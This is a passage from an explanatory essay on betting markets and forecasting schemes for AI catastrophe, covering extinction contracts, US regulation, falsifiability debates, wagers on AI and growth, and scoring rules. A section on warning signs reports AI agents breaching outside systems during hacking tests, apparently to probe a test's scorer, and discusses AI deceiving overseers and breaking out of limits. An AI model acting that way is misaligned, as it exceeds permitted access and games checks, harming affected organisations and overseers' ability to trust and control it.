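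The wait for a payout also lets inconsistent prices persist. Suppose that "yes" on extinction from any cause costs 5 cents and "no" on extinction from AI costs 93. Someone who buys both for 98 cents is sure to receive a dollar if humanity survives. But over five years the return is about 0.4% a year, so a trader could notice the conjunction fallacy and sensibly leave it alone.

### Betting on the return of Jesus Christ

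Polymarket has a real-money contract on the Second Coming in which belief matters very little. It resolves to "yes" if the event occurs by the end of 2026 according to "a consensus of credible sources", under the rules on Accrue's *Will Jesus Christ return before 2027?*. Within three days of opening, an earlier version covering 2025 had attracted over $100,000 and settled at 3%, which prompted Eric Neyman to write *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* (2025).

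Traders had little financial incentive to sell "yes" down to zero. Pushing the price to 1% would have required locking up over a million dollars until the end of the year for a return of about 1%. Even at the 3% price, "no" paid about 4% a year, roughly the same as US Treasury bills.

Neyman found it harder to explain why anyone bought "yes". He doubted that many believers in an imminent return trade on prediction markets. He also didn't think there was a 3% chance that Polymarket would resolve the question wrongly, though a commenter pointed out that it had recently resolved a contract on a Ukrainian minerals deal to "yes" when there was no deal. Some people surely bought as a joke, but a few had spent hundreds of dollars, which Neyman thought was a lot to spend on a joke.

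He preferred a theory from Jesse Richardson, a friend who trades on Polymarket. Richardson thought "yes" buyers were betting that "no" holders would later want their cash back. To exit early, a "no" holder must in effect buy a "yes" to cancel his position. If an election or a war gave traders something more exciting to bet on, enough "no" holders might do this at once to raise the price of "yes" to 6%, and the early "yes" buyers would double their money.

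The same thing had happened in the 2024 US presidential election. In late October, "yes" on Kamala Harris winning Kentucky cost about 0.3 cents. By election day the price had risen to about 1.5 cents, because people who had bet against her needed cash for other election bets. Her chance of winning the state was still about 0.1%, but anyone who had bought in late October could sell for five times what they had paid.

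The trade can also give an extinction contract resale value, which the earlier argument ruled out by assuming that each later buyer wants the payout. A "no" holder who buys "yes" to release his money doesn't care about the payout, and the release is worth more to him the longer the contract has left to run. "Yes" on extinction can therefore have a positive price even among perfectly informed traders, though the price depends on how badly they want cash rather than on the risk of extinction. As Neyman observes, a contract called "This Market Will Resolve No At The End Of 2025" could trade above zero for the same reason.

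The theory is probably incomplete. One commenter objected that "yes" loses value every day as the deadline approaches, so its buyers profit only if the rush for cash is larger than traders already expect. Another relayed a claim by a leading Manifold trader who knew the biggest "yes" holders. The trader described them as very smart and said they were partly motivated by Polymarket's rewards for keeping offers open to other traders. When a price is below 10%, traders must post offers on both sides to earn those rewards, which includes offering to buy "yes".

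Later events gave people more non-religious reasons to trade. According to Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026), people placed about $3.3 million on the 2025 contract. In February 2026, Polymarket opened a side market on whether the odds of a return before 2027 would pass 5% by the 17th of that month. Gizmodo's *Checking in on Polymarket* (2026) describes bettors in the side market buying "yes" on the original contract to push its odds above 5%. They got it to 4.7%. *Polymarket Traders Vote on Jesus' Return* (Capozzalo and Squiffs, 2026) reports that around the same time a user accidentally put up $70,000 in rewards for trading the contract, and volumes surged. By June the total volume was $63.2 million.

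The price that month was 2.1%. CryptoSlate's *Will Jesus Christ return before 2027?* interprets it as a judgment about whether Christ could return by so early a deadline. A simpler reading is that the price reflects the return on holding "no", which cost about 98 cents with roughly half a year to go, and so again returned about 4% a year. An extinction contract of the same length could trade at the same price for the same reason, and a newspaper could report that price as a one-in-fifty chance of human extinction.

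### Paying traders to wait

Exchanges can reduce the cost of waiting by paying interest. In December 2026, Kalshi was paying eligible users in the United States 3.5% a year on cash and open positions if their balance averaged at least $250 over the month, though the rate can change at any time. At that rate, a trader who could earn 4% elsewhere gives up only half a percentage point a year, and the threshold for a ten-year contract falls from 32 cents to about 5 cents.

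Polymarket introduced a 4% reward with the stated aim of keeping long-term prices accurate. As of March 2026, the reward covered only a list of political contracts, such as those on the 2028 presidential election and on whether Xi Jinping would leave office before 2027, and did not cover the Jesus contract.

Interest makes prices on ordinary events more accurate, as Polymarket hopes, because it narrows the range of wrong prices that traders leave uncorrected, but it can't do this for extinction. Interest makes it cheaper to hold "no", which lets sellers push the price of "yes" further down, while "yes" remains worthless to anyone who holds it to the end. If traders were well informed and earned full interest, the price of "yes" would approach zero whether they thought the chance of extinction was one in a million or one in two.

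A commenter on Neyman's post proposed another fix: dropping the requirement that the prices of "yes" and "no" add up to a dollar. If a dollar at settlement is worth 90 cents today, "yes" on a 10% event would cost 9 cents and "no" would cost 81, so the ratio of the prices, one to nine, would give the right odds. But this fix also relies on "yes" buyers valuing their winnings.

Manifold has tried lending traders mana, its play money, against their open bets, at one time automatically and without interest. The loans let a trader make other bets before her open ones resolve. They also suit someone who is sure that the world will end before 2030, since she can borrow against bets that resolve after that and expect never to repay. This resembles Caplan's pay-first bet, except that the pessimist receives play money. Neyman thinks such loans are much safer with play money than with real money.

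### Questions that cancel

Manifold's question "Will AI wipe out humanity by 2030? [resolves N/A in 2027]" is designed to remove the advantage that "no" has in the ordinary question, where it pays out if humanity survives. If people are still around in 2027, Manifold cancels the question and returns all stakes. If they aren't, nobody collects. As long as the cancellation also undoes profits from early sales, no trader can gain or lose mana on the question.

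On 20 September 2024 this version stood at 12% and the ordinary one at 7%. This gap would be expected if people betting on "no" for profit were holding down the ordinary price. But the 12% is no more trustworthy, because a trader who exaggerates loses only the use of some mana until 2027. The price is in effect a poll in which people with more spare mana get more votes. The two questions may also have attracted different people, and a single enthusiast can move a thinly traded price by several points.

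Other questions are cancelled if humanity goes extinct. Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* resolves to N/A if everyone is dead. Its answers include an international moratorium, an "AI winter" in which progress stalls, and a benign superintelligence. Traders can win only by being right in a future where they are alive, so they have the ordinary incentive to trade on what they believe. An observer can infer from the prices which route to survival traders think most likely, but not whether they expect to survive. Prices could stay the same even if traders came to believe that extinction was twice as likely, as long as their views on the routes to survival did not change.

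Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe* tries to get round this by asking about the past. Its creator promises to poll philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and any superintelligences in 2100 on what probability people should have given in 2023 to AI causing extinction, or something worse, before 2075. In September 2025, after 17 people had traded, the price was 38%. A trader who expects the survivors to decide that the risk was high can buy in the hope of a profit. But the experts will all come from a world that survived, which may change how they judge the danger. Traders must also wait over seventy years for the result, and one commenter asked what would happen if the creator was dead by then.

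### What US law allows

An American exchange that wanted to list an AI-catastrophe contract for real money would have to deal with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that regulates futures and registered prediction markets. Cleary Gottlieb's *The CFTC Proposes Rules in Connection With the Special Rule* explains that, under a "special rule" from Congress, the agency may decide that a contract is against the public interest if it involves unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, or an activity the agency has ruled similar.

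The agency's own Regulation 40.11 went further. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* describes it as a flat prohibition on listing contracts that refer to any of the five activities. The agency proposed changes in June 2026, summarised in Skadden's *CFTC Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Prediction Markets* (2026), and approved a final rule on 4 December. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) reports that the agency will have a 90-day process for reviewing contracts on the five activities and can block those it finds contrary to the public interest. The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026) reports that the new rule takes effect after 60 days, so the old version remains in force until early February 2027.

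The list doesn't include AI or death as such. A contract on a million deaths after an AI system accidentally shut down a power grid would probably fall outside it. A contract on deaths from a virus that terrorists designed with AI would be clearly connected to terrorism. A takeover by an AI acting on its own is harder to classify, because it might look like a war or a crime but have no human behind it. A contract on extinction from any cause would cover nuclear war too. The agency could later add AI disasters to the list if it ruled that they were similar to the activities already there.

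The CFTC's June proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), set out factors for the agency to weigh when a contract does fall under the rule, including whether the price would give the public useful information, whether trading would threaten the integrity of the market, and whether the exchange could administer the contract properly. An exchange could make a decent case on the first factor for a contract on a limited AI disaster, because the winners would be alive to collect. It would have much more trouble with a contract on extinction, because the price would reveal little about the danger.

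## Whether claims of catastrophe can be tested before a bet expires

An extinction question can only ever be seen to resolve to "no", because nobody would be left to see a "yes". Some critics make a similar complaint about the forecasts behind such questions. They say that nothing that happens before a catastrophe could show the pessimists to be wrong. If they are right, a better-designed contract won't fix the problem, because it lies in the claim itself.

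### The charge of unfalsifiability

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this complaint at length in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded the AI company Mechanize, and their critics tell them that their work will destroy the world. The paper criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that training methods like today's would give AI systems strange goals of their own, and that powerful enough systems would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those goals.

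Barnett and colleagues want Yudkowsky and Soares's theory to make testable predictions about the weaker systems that come before superintelligence, and without those they call it "functionally unfalsifiable". They accept that it would be unreasonable to demand direct evidence of a murderous superintelligence. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easily developers would get them to behave, and have since treated every surprise as compatible with their theory. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's friendliness is poor evidence about its motives, because training taught it to talk that way. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could be just as suspicious of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office, since a poisoner might do the same.

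The essay also claims that the theory would most naturally predict that AI systems would be plotting to kill everyone by now, and that people rarely, if ever, catch them doing so. But a theory that predicts this is testable, and the evidence so far counts against it. A more careful charge is that the theory's natural predictions failed, and its defenders dropped them but kept the theory. This is more useful than the general charge that the theory can't be tested, because anyone can check it against what the pessimists wrote at the time.

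Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* defend the pessimists' method. One argues that a chain of logic can be good evidence about the future, that the worrying behaviour may not appear until AI systems are very capable, and that when researchers produce it earlier, people dismiss the experiment as artificial. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* agrees with Barnett and colleagues' criticism. Its author is wary of giving doom a high probability, partly because pessimists offer such different arguments for it, but doesn't think their disagreement is much evidence that the danger is small.

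Yudkowsky answers that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. A person playing chess against the program Stockfish can't predict its moves, but she can safely predict that she will lose. But we know this because Stockfish has beaten so many people, and a spectator would still expect her position to get worse before she lost. Similarly, an astronomer who foresees an asteroid strike may not know the asteroid's colour, but should be able to say where to point a telescope next month. Pessimists therefore can't be expected to predict most things about the next few years, but they should be able to predict some of them.

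### What survival can refute

A dated claim of certain extinction, such as "AI will have killed everyone by 1 January 2030", is easy to refute, because it is false if anyone is alive on 2 January. Nobody could confirm it, but a pay-first bet doesn't require confirmation. Harold Camping's prediction of the Rapture was nearly a claim of this kind. Few people who worry about AI say that extinction is certain by a particular date.

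The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a claim about what would happen if someone built a superintelligence. It doesn't specify when anyone will build one, so a contract reaching its expiry date cannot refute it. If nobody has built one by 2035, for example, the claim could still be true.

A contract could set its deadline relative to an event instead of using a fixed calendar date. Manifold's *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying* does roughly this, starting when AI systems receive a larger share of world output than human workers do. If people are still alive after that, the market resolves on whether Yudkowsky publicly admits within two years that he was wrong. Manifold cancels the question if everyone dies in those two years. The price in April 2025, 34%, mostly reflected how willing traders thought Yudkowsky was to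 concede. But the same event would be a good starting point for a better contract. If someone predicted that humanity would be dead within two years of it, survivors could check that claim.

Most worried people offer a probability, and survival barely tests it. Suppose an observer gives even odds to two theories, one with a hazard rate of 10% a year and the other with 0.1%. The chance of surviving three years is 0.9^3, or 0.729, on the high-hazard theory, and 0.999^3, or 0.997, on the low-hazard one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the high-hazard theory after three years of survival is

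0.729 / (0.729 + 0.997) = 0.42.

Three years without a catastrophe lower her confidence in a theory that implies a high annual risk from 50% to about 42%. If the theory implies a risk of only 1% a year, the same three years barely change her confidence.

| Years of survival | Probability that the hazard is 10% a year rather than 0.1% | Probability that the hazard is 1% a year rather than 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
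| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 42% | 49% |
| 10 | 26% | 48% |
| 20 | 11% | 45% |

The calculation assumes a constant hazard. A pessimist who thinks the danger begins only when AI systems outperform the best human experts can say that the hazard has been close to zero so far, so surviving this long is no evidence against her view. That reply is fair if she specified the threshold in advance, but Barnett and colleagues have a good case against her if she moves it each time AI systems reach it.

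### Why the optimist never loses

In each of 2,000 hypothetical worlds, an optimist bets a pessimist that humanity will last three more years. The yearly risk of extinction is 10% in half of the worlds and 0.1% in the other half. After three years, 729 of the high-risk worlds and 997 of the low-risk worlds still have people in them. The optimist has won in all 1,726 of these, and no one is left in the other 274 to record that the pessimist was right.

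People would therefore see a perfect record of betting on survival in a dangerous world as well as in a safe one. Bryan Caplan's unbeaten run in public bets is impressive where people could have seen him lose, but an unbeaten run of bets against extinction would be automatic, because nobody would be left to see a loss. Someone who wins ten bets that humanity will last until 2030 has made only one observation, because all ten depend on the same fact.

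Survival is probably some evidence of safety, even though nobody could have observed anything else. Dangerous worlds made up half of the 2,000 at the start but only 42% of those with people left, so a survivor who doesn't know which kind she lives in has some reason to lean towards the safe kind. But she shouldn't measure the strength of that reason by counting the optimist's wins.

A better measure is the bit, the amount of evidence that doubles the odds on one theory against another. Each year of survival favors a theory that puts the annual risk at 0.1% over one that puts it at 10% by log2(0.999 / 0.9), or about 0.15 bits, so one bit takes between six and seven years. A bet on something that might happen sooner, and that either side could live to win, can provide a bit within hours.

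### A gold medal in mathematics

Yudkowsky made such a bet with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected AI to advance more smoothly than Yudkowsky did. It concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, from early 2022, Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. They staked credibility, measured in bits. Yudkowsky would gain one bit if an AI won gold, because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had. If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain log2(0.92 / 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit.

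In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal results on the International Math Olympiad. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that OpenAI tested its model under the contestants' rules, in two 4.5-hour sessions with no tools or internet. OpenAI also claimed to have used only general-purpose techniques. The terms of the bet were somewhat unclear about whether the AI had to exist before the contest or only by the end of the year. Christiano discussed this question on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The market resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result.

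Christiano had written down in advance what he would conclude, which bettors rarely do. A gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt jump in AI's abilities, from about 30% to 50%. He warned that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and had little bearing on deep facts about intelligence.

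The result is therefore only indirect evidence about extinction. A hypothetical observer might put the chance of catastrophe at 40% after a hard takeoff and 10% otherwise. If she follows Christiano and raises her probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, her overall probability of catastrophe rises from 19% to 25%.

Many people who weren't especially afraid of AI also expected a gold medal. One commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* thought most people working in deep learning would side with Yudkowsky and put the probability above 16%. Another had found the Manifold market at 58% and bet it down to 40%. Yudkowsky and Christiano had also looked for an event that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he too would risk being badly surprised, but they found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days".

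In the comments, Yudkowsky named some events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano offered to bet on something similar, giving a 25% chance to four consecutive years before 2045 with growth above 10%, caused by automation. Yudkowsky, the more pessimistic of the two, would have bet against this boom because he expected the world to end first. But he could win only once the end looked too close to leave time for four such years, and Christiano admitted that paying out at that point was "kind of unsatisfying".

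### Bets on the economy

In the largest recent bet on AI and growth, agreed over two days in August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US output per person, after inflation, rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, in any quarter up to the end of 2033. Growth is measured from the previous peak so that an ordinary rebound from a recession does not count. The bet settles as soon as official data show such a quarter, and no money is held in escrow.

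The odds imply a 20% probability of a boom, but the bettors' own estimates could both be higher, because a dollar may well be worth less to its holder during an enormous boom. If it is worth half as much, MacAskill's side should accept only if they put the chance of a boom above one in three, and Moll's side could put it at 30% and still expect to gain. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or other existential risks, so his calculation depends on how useful donations would be by then.

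The bet's terms don't require the growth to be good for people, which complicates reading the bet as a forecast of safety. The parties agreed to divide output by the number of human beings, even if official statistics one day count AI systems in the population. If a disaster killed a little over 13% of Americans while automated production continued unchanged, output per person would rise by 15% and MacAskill's side would win. Such a disaster would more likely wreck production too.

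Caplan's bet with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, deliberately mixes good and bad outcomes. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to the end of 2044, inflation-adjusted world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky breaks even at a probability of one in six. Quadrupling by 2044 would take growth of about 7.2% a year, and Karnofsky believes he would have lost the same bet over every earlier twenty-year period.

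Karnofsky expects AI to change the economy dramatically but is undecided about whether the change will be good. Caplan, who judges the result himself, has promised to count strange kinds of production, including goods that misaligned AI systems make in outer space for their own purposes. An AI takeover that left people alive could therefore count as a boom. The financial stakes are void if either man dies before the bet settles, so a catastrophe pays Karnofsky only if it halves the world economy and both men live until settlement.

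In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered the blogger Scott Alexander a $5,000 bet that AI would not meaningfully disrupt the American economy within three years. *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects* argues that people should show what AI does now and stop predicting what it will do. DeBoer would lose if any of 17 conditions failed by 14 February 2029. For example, unemployment must be no higher than 18%, real output must be between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level, and the S&P 500 must not have fallen by more than 60% or risen by more than 225%.

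These ranges are so wide that deBoer could win even after a depression. Yet Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* gave him only a 60% chance that month, probably because of the condition that no occupational category in the official statistics loses half its jobs. Commenters disagreed about whether this covers only broad groups or also narrow ones such as interpreters and translators. zeshen would take deBoer's side on every condition except this one, because some categories are small (*zeshen's shortform*). deBoer could lose a bet that was meant to be about the whole economy because a single profession lost half its jobs.

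Manifold's *Will the US economy still be normal* prices the conditions separately. It gave the condition on job categories a 71% chance of holding, the one on productivity growth 78%, and three others 85% or 86%. If those five were independent, the chance of all five holding would be about 34%, far below the 60% for all 17. Traders may expect one big disruption to break several conditions at once, or thin trading may have left the prices inconsistent.

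TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a summary of an interview with deBoer, reports that Alexander proposed a ten-year term instead of a three-year one and that the bet remained unsettled. DeBoer took this as a retreat from an extravagant claim, but the claim he quoted was Dario Amodei's. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander (June 2026) puts the chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Someone with those estimates should refuse a three-year bet at even odds and welcome a ten-year one.

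Alexander also expects the economy to absorb AI slowly. In *My AI Opinions* he predicts that superhuman AI will usually arrive before businesses have finished adopting AI of roughly human ability. If he is right, systems capable of a catastrophe could exist while economic statistics still look fairly normal, and every bet on those statistics would lag behind the danger.

Another weakness of unemployment as a test is that it can rise for reasons unrelated to AI. In *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$*, Grilo (2025) agreed to donate $2,000 to a cause of Manheim's choice if average US unemployment in 2027 is above 8%, and to receive $1,000 for a cause of his own if it isn't. Manheim breaks even on average if the probability of unemployment above 8% is one in three. He would win even if a banking crisis, rather than automation, caused the rise.

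The table shows which answer each of four people would bet on if they cared about winning only when they were alive to collect.

| Event | Expects fast, safe progress | Expects a boom, then catastrophe | Expects catastrophe before any boom | Expects little change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins mathematics gold by 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| US output per person jumps 15% by 2033 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
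| World output quadruples or halves by 2044 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The US economy breaks one of deBoer's conditions by 2029 | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The side someone takes in these bets doesn't reveal whether they expect fast progress to be safe or to end in catastrophe. On the three economic events, a person who expects a sudden end would even bet with the sceptics, because if she is alive to settle the bet, the AI she feared has probably not arrived. The bets are decent tests of how fast AI will change the economy, and people who fear AI often expect that change to be fast, but the bets don't test whether it will end in catastrophe.

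Splitting Karnofsky's bet in two could improve it. A separate wager on world output falling by half because of AI would distinguish people who expect a boom from people who expect a slow disaster, though it wouldn't attract anyone who expects a sudden end.

### Bets on protective policy

Simon Lermen, the critic of pay-first bets, proposes that pessimists bet on policies that would make people safer. His examples include an American moratorium on data centres before 2030 and a serious agreement between the United States and China on advanced AI. If a pessimist bets that such a policy will pass and wins, she is paid in a future where she expects to live longer and can use the money. If she loses, she loses money she expected to have little time to spend.

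This puts her in the position of the homeowner buying fire insurance. Suppose she and an optimist agree that a moratorium has a 10% chance, but a dollar would be worth twice as much to her if it passed. She will then pay up to 18 cents for a contract that the optimist values at 10. They can trade at 14 cents because they disagree about the danger, even though they agree on the moratorium's chances.

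An observer would have trouble inferring a pessimist's belief about catastrophe from a bet on a moratorium, since the pessimist might simply think that Congress is more likely to act. The bet also pushes the market price away from the real chance of a moratorium, which is what most people would want to learn from the price. Nor is it obvious which side to take, because someone who wants money to prevent a catastrophe may need it most when a policy narrowly fails and the campaign has to continue. Critics of the idea add that a $100 bet on a moratorium is a $100 reward for whoever helps to block it.

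### Warning signs

The pessimists who told Cowen that a deceptive AI would give no warning can give that answer to every interim bet without contradicting themselves. But if a pessimist expects no more visible trouble before a catastrophe than an optimist expects in a safe world, quiet years are not evidence against her view, but visible trouble is not evidence for it either.

Pessimists have warned for years that capable AI systems would break out of the limits people set for them, so it is natural to count the security incidents of 2026 as predicted signs. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three real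 organisations during badly configured tests.

They count heavily against anyone who expected AI to remain a passive tool, but much less against Barnett and colleagues, who also expect AI systems to misbehave. Their essay lists "reward hacking", in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted, among the most plausible future risks. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, which is close to reward hacking.

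The pessimists did not discover reward hacking either. A commenter on *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* traces it to a 1998 paper about a simulated cyclist. The cyclist rode in circles because the programmers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away.

How much an incident should raise confidence in the pessimist's theory depends on the theory it is compared with. Suppose the chance of an incident of this kind by the end of 2026 was 80% under the pessimist's theory, 60% under the theory of an optimist like Barnett, and 10% under the theory that AI is a passive tool. An observer who started at even odds between the pessimist and the passive-tool theory should now be 89% confident in the pessimist. If she started at even odds between the pessimist and the optimist, she should be only 57% confident, and a year without incidents would have lowered her confidence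 from 50% to 33%. A pessimist who grows more confident after each incident has to accept that years without incidents would have made her less confident, so her theory is already testable.

Nobody can now establish what each side would have said in 2025, and both sides have a reason to remember expecting what happened. This is the best argument for writing the bets down early, even if the stakes are tiny.

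A moderately capable AI may get caught deceiving people, while a more capable one avoids detection. A pessimist who believes this should expect incidents to become common and then rare. An optimist who trusts developers to fix their mistakes expects the same pattern, so a bet on the number of incidents would settle little between them.

Barnett and colleagues disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether the fixes will last. Barnett and colleagues argue that AI systems will pass through a long stage in which they can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and that developers will use this stage to find and correct problems. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI systems to captive dragons that, however slowly they grow, will "look at each other and nod and then roast you" once they mature. Traders could bet on whether a kind of break-out that a developer says it has fixed will reappear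 in its next, more capable model. Outside testers would look for it under conditions the model can't recognise as a test. Two people who agree about the speed of AI progress could take opposite sides of that bet, and both should still be alive when it settles.

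## Scoring forecasts without waiting for the outcome

Interim bets pay out while both sides are alive, but they are mostly about how fast AI is advancing. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) argues that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Researchers who want a probability for extinction itself have tried paying forecasters now, instead of in 2100, according to how their answers compare with other people's. It is hard to reward honest forecasts this way, because the organiser doesn't know the right answer either.

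### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters into two separate teams and pay each person according to how close her forecast is to the other team's median. The penalty grows with the square of the distance.

Suppose a forecaster's prize is $100, minus $1 for each squared percentage point of distance between her forecast and the other team's median. She thinks the chance of extinction is 10%, and that the other team's median is equally likely to be 10% or 2%.

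| Her report | Prize if the other median is 10% | Prize if the other median is 2% | Expected prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 | $36 | $68 |
| 6% | $84 | $84 | $84 |
| 2% | $36 | $100 | $68 |

She does best by reporting 6% rather than her own estimate. Her best report is always the average of what she expects the other team's median to be, so reporting honestly is best only if that average equals her own estimate. It will if she thinks the other team is competent, hard-working and likely to read the evidence as she does. The actual risk of extinction doesn't affect the payment. If both teams settle on 1%, everyone collects the full prize, even if the right answer was 50%.

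Karger and colleagues illustrate the problem with three forecasters who are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win only if all three answers match. Agreement on any of these answers is stable, because no forecaster gains by changing hers alone. But if everyone knows that at least one forecaster always does the serious modelling, and expects anyone who does it to reach the same answer, only 500 million is stable.

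The second condition is doubtful for AI. Vasco Grilo and Greg Colbourn had both thought hard about extinction before they bet on it, but their estimates were far apart. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it. If forecasters can't find the accurate answer independently, they may find it easier to coordinate on a round number or a famous person's estimate.

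Private information is another problem. A forecaster who has read an important article that nobody on the other team has seen has an incentive to ignore it. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance, so the organisers need to keep membership anonymous.

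In June 2021 the researchers tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online. The participants answered ten questions, on matters such as the oil price and the temperature in New York, that would all resolve at the end of the month. One group competed for prizes based on the actual outcomes. A second competed for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. A control group knew that its prizes would go to random members. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the first group, −0.52 for the second and −0.34 for the control group. On another measure, which also took account of the ranges people gave, the first group did slightly better than the second.

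This is encouraging, but the superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on the actual outcomes, so participants were trying to match people who had a financial incentive to be right. Nobody can offer a panel the same incentive for forecasts about extinction.

The researchers' second study, in August 2020, had no such anchor. Two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect American deaths from Covid. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. But their pooled median forecast for deaths in 2021 was about 110,000, and the actual toll had reached nearly 317,000 by the end of September. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though the average difference was only about 15%.

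### Peer prediction and truth serum

Peer prediction pays someone according to how well her answer predicts another person's answer. Suppose two testers separately examine an AI system that is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Each tester has an 80% chance of seeing a warning sign if the system is dangerous and a 20% chance if it is safe. A tester who sees a warning sign should think there is a 68% chance that the other saw one too.

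When a tester reports a warning, the organiser forecasts on her behalf a 68% chance that the other tester will report one too. When she reports no warning, the forecast is 32%. Her payment is $1 minus the squared error of that forecast. If the other tester is honest, she expects about 78 cents for telling the truth and 65 cents for lying.

But if both testers always report a warning, each receives about 90 cents without looking at the system. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) explain in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* that the most common remedies compare people's answers across many similar tasks. This might work for testers who examine hundreds of systems, but there is only one question about whether humanity will go extinct. The basic version of the scheme also requires the organiser to know the 80% and the 20%, and people disagree about such numbers for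 extinction.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, doesn't require the organiser to know them. Each respondent gives her own answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. She earns points for accurate predictions and for choosing an answer that proves more common than people predicted. The second part of her score is

log2(actual share ÷ average predicted share),

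where the average is a geometric mean. Suppose the question is whether the risk of extinction exceeds 5%. If 30% of people say yes and the average prediction was 20%, everyone who said yes scores 0.58. If the average prediction for "no" was 79%, everyone who said no scores −0.17.

The method rewards honesty because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Someone who believes that the risk exceeds 5% will usually expect more people to share that belief than someone who doesn't. She therefore expects others to underestimate how common her answer is. In a large group of rational people with the same initial beliefs, nobody can expect to score better by lying if everyone else is honest. The method encourages people to give their honest opinions, but those opinions may still be wrong.

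### Markets that end at random

Srinivasan and colleagues propose a self-resolving market in which forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and state a probability. After each forecast, the market has a small chance of closing. The last forecast then takes the place of the outcome, and earlier forecasters earn money if they moved the probability towards it.

Let *r* be the last forecast, *q* a forecaster's own probability and *q*₀ the probability just before hers. Her score is

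*r* × ln(*q* / *q*₀) + (1 − *r*) × ln((1 − *q*) / (1 − *q*₀)).

Suppose the organiser pays $100 per point and a forecaster raises the forecast probability of extinction from 5% to 10%. She earns $3.56 if the last forecast is 12% and loses $1.67 if it is 5%.

The last few forecasters receive a flat fee because they would have a reason to exaggerate if they were scored. Two people who agree on a confident answer score better than two who agree on an uncertain one, so a forecaster can gain by pushing the next person towards certainty. If enough people with information of their own come after her, she has little influence on the last forecast, and honesty becomes her best strategy. An organiser who wants an average of 50 scored forecasters and 10 on a flat fee should set the chance of closing after each forecast at one in 60.

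This design handles lazy agreement better than the two-tester example does. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody improves on anyone else's forecast, so all the scored forecasters receive nothing.

The proof assumes that forecasters are rational, indifferent to risk and start with the same beliefs, and that they all know this about one another. Each must also have some evidence of her own that is independent of everyone else's, given the true answer. People who forecast extinction fit these assumptions poorly. Many of them have read the same few essays, so the tenth forecast may add little to the first. They also disagree about how to interpret evidence they share, as Yudkowsky and Barnett do about friendly chatbots. And if everyone does start with the same beliefs but those beliefs are badly wrong, the last forecast can be badly wrong too, and the people who helped produce it still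 get paid.

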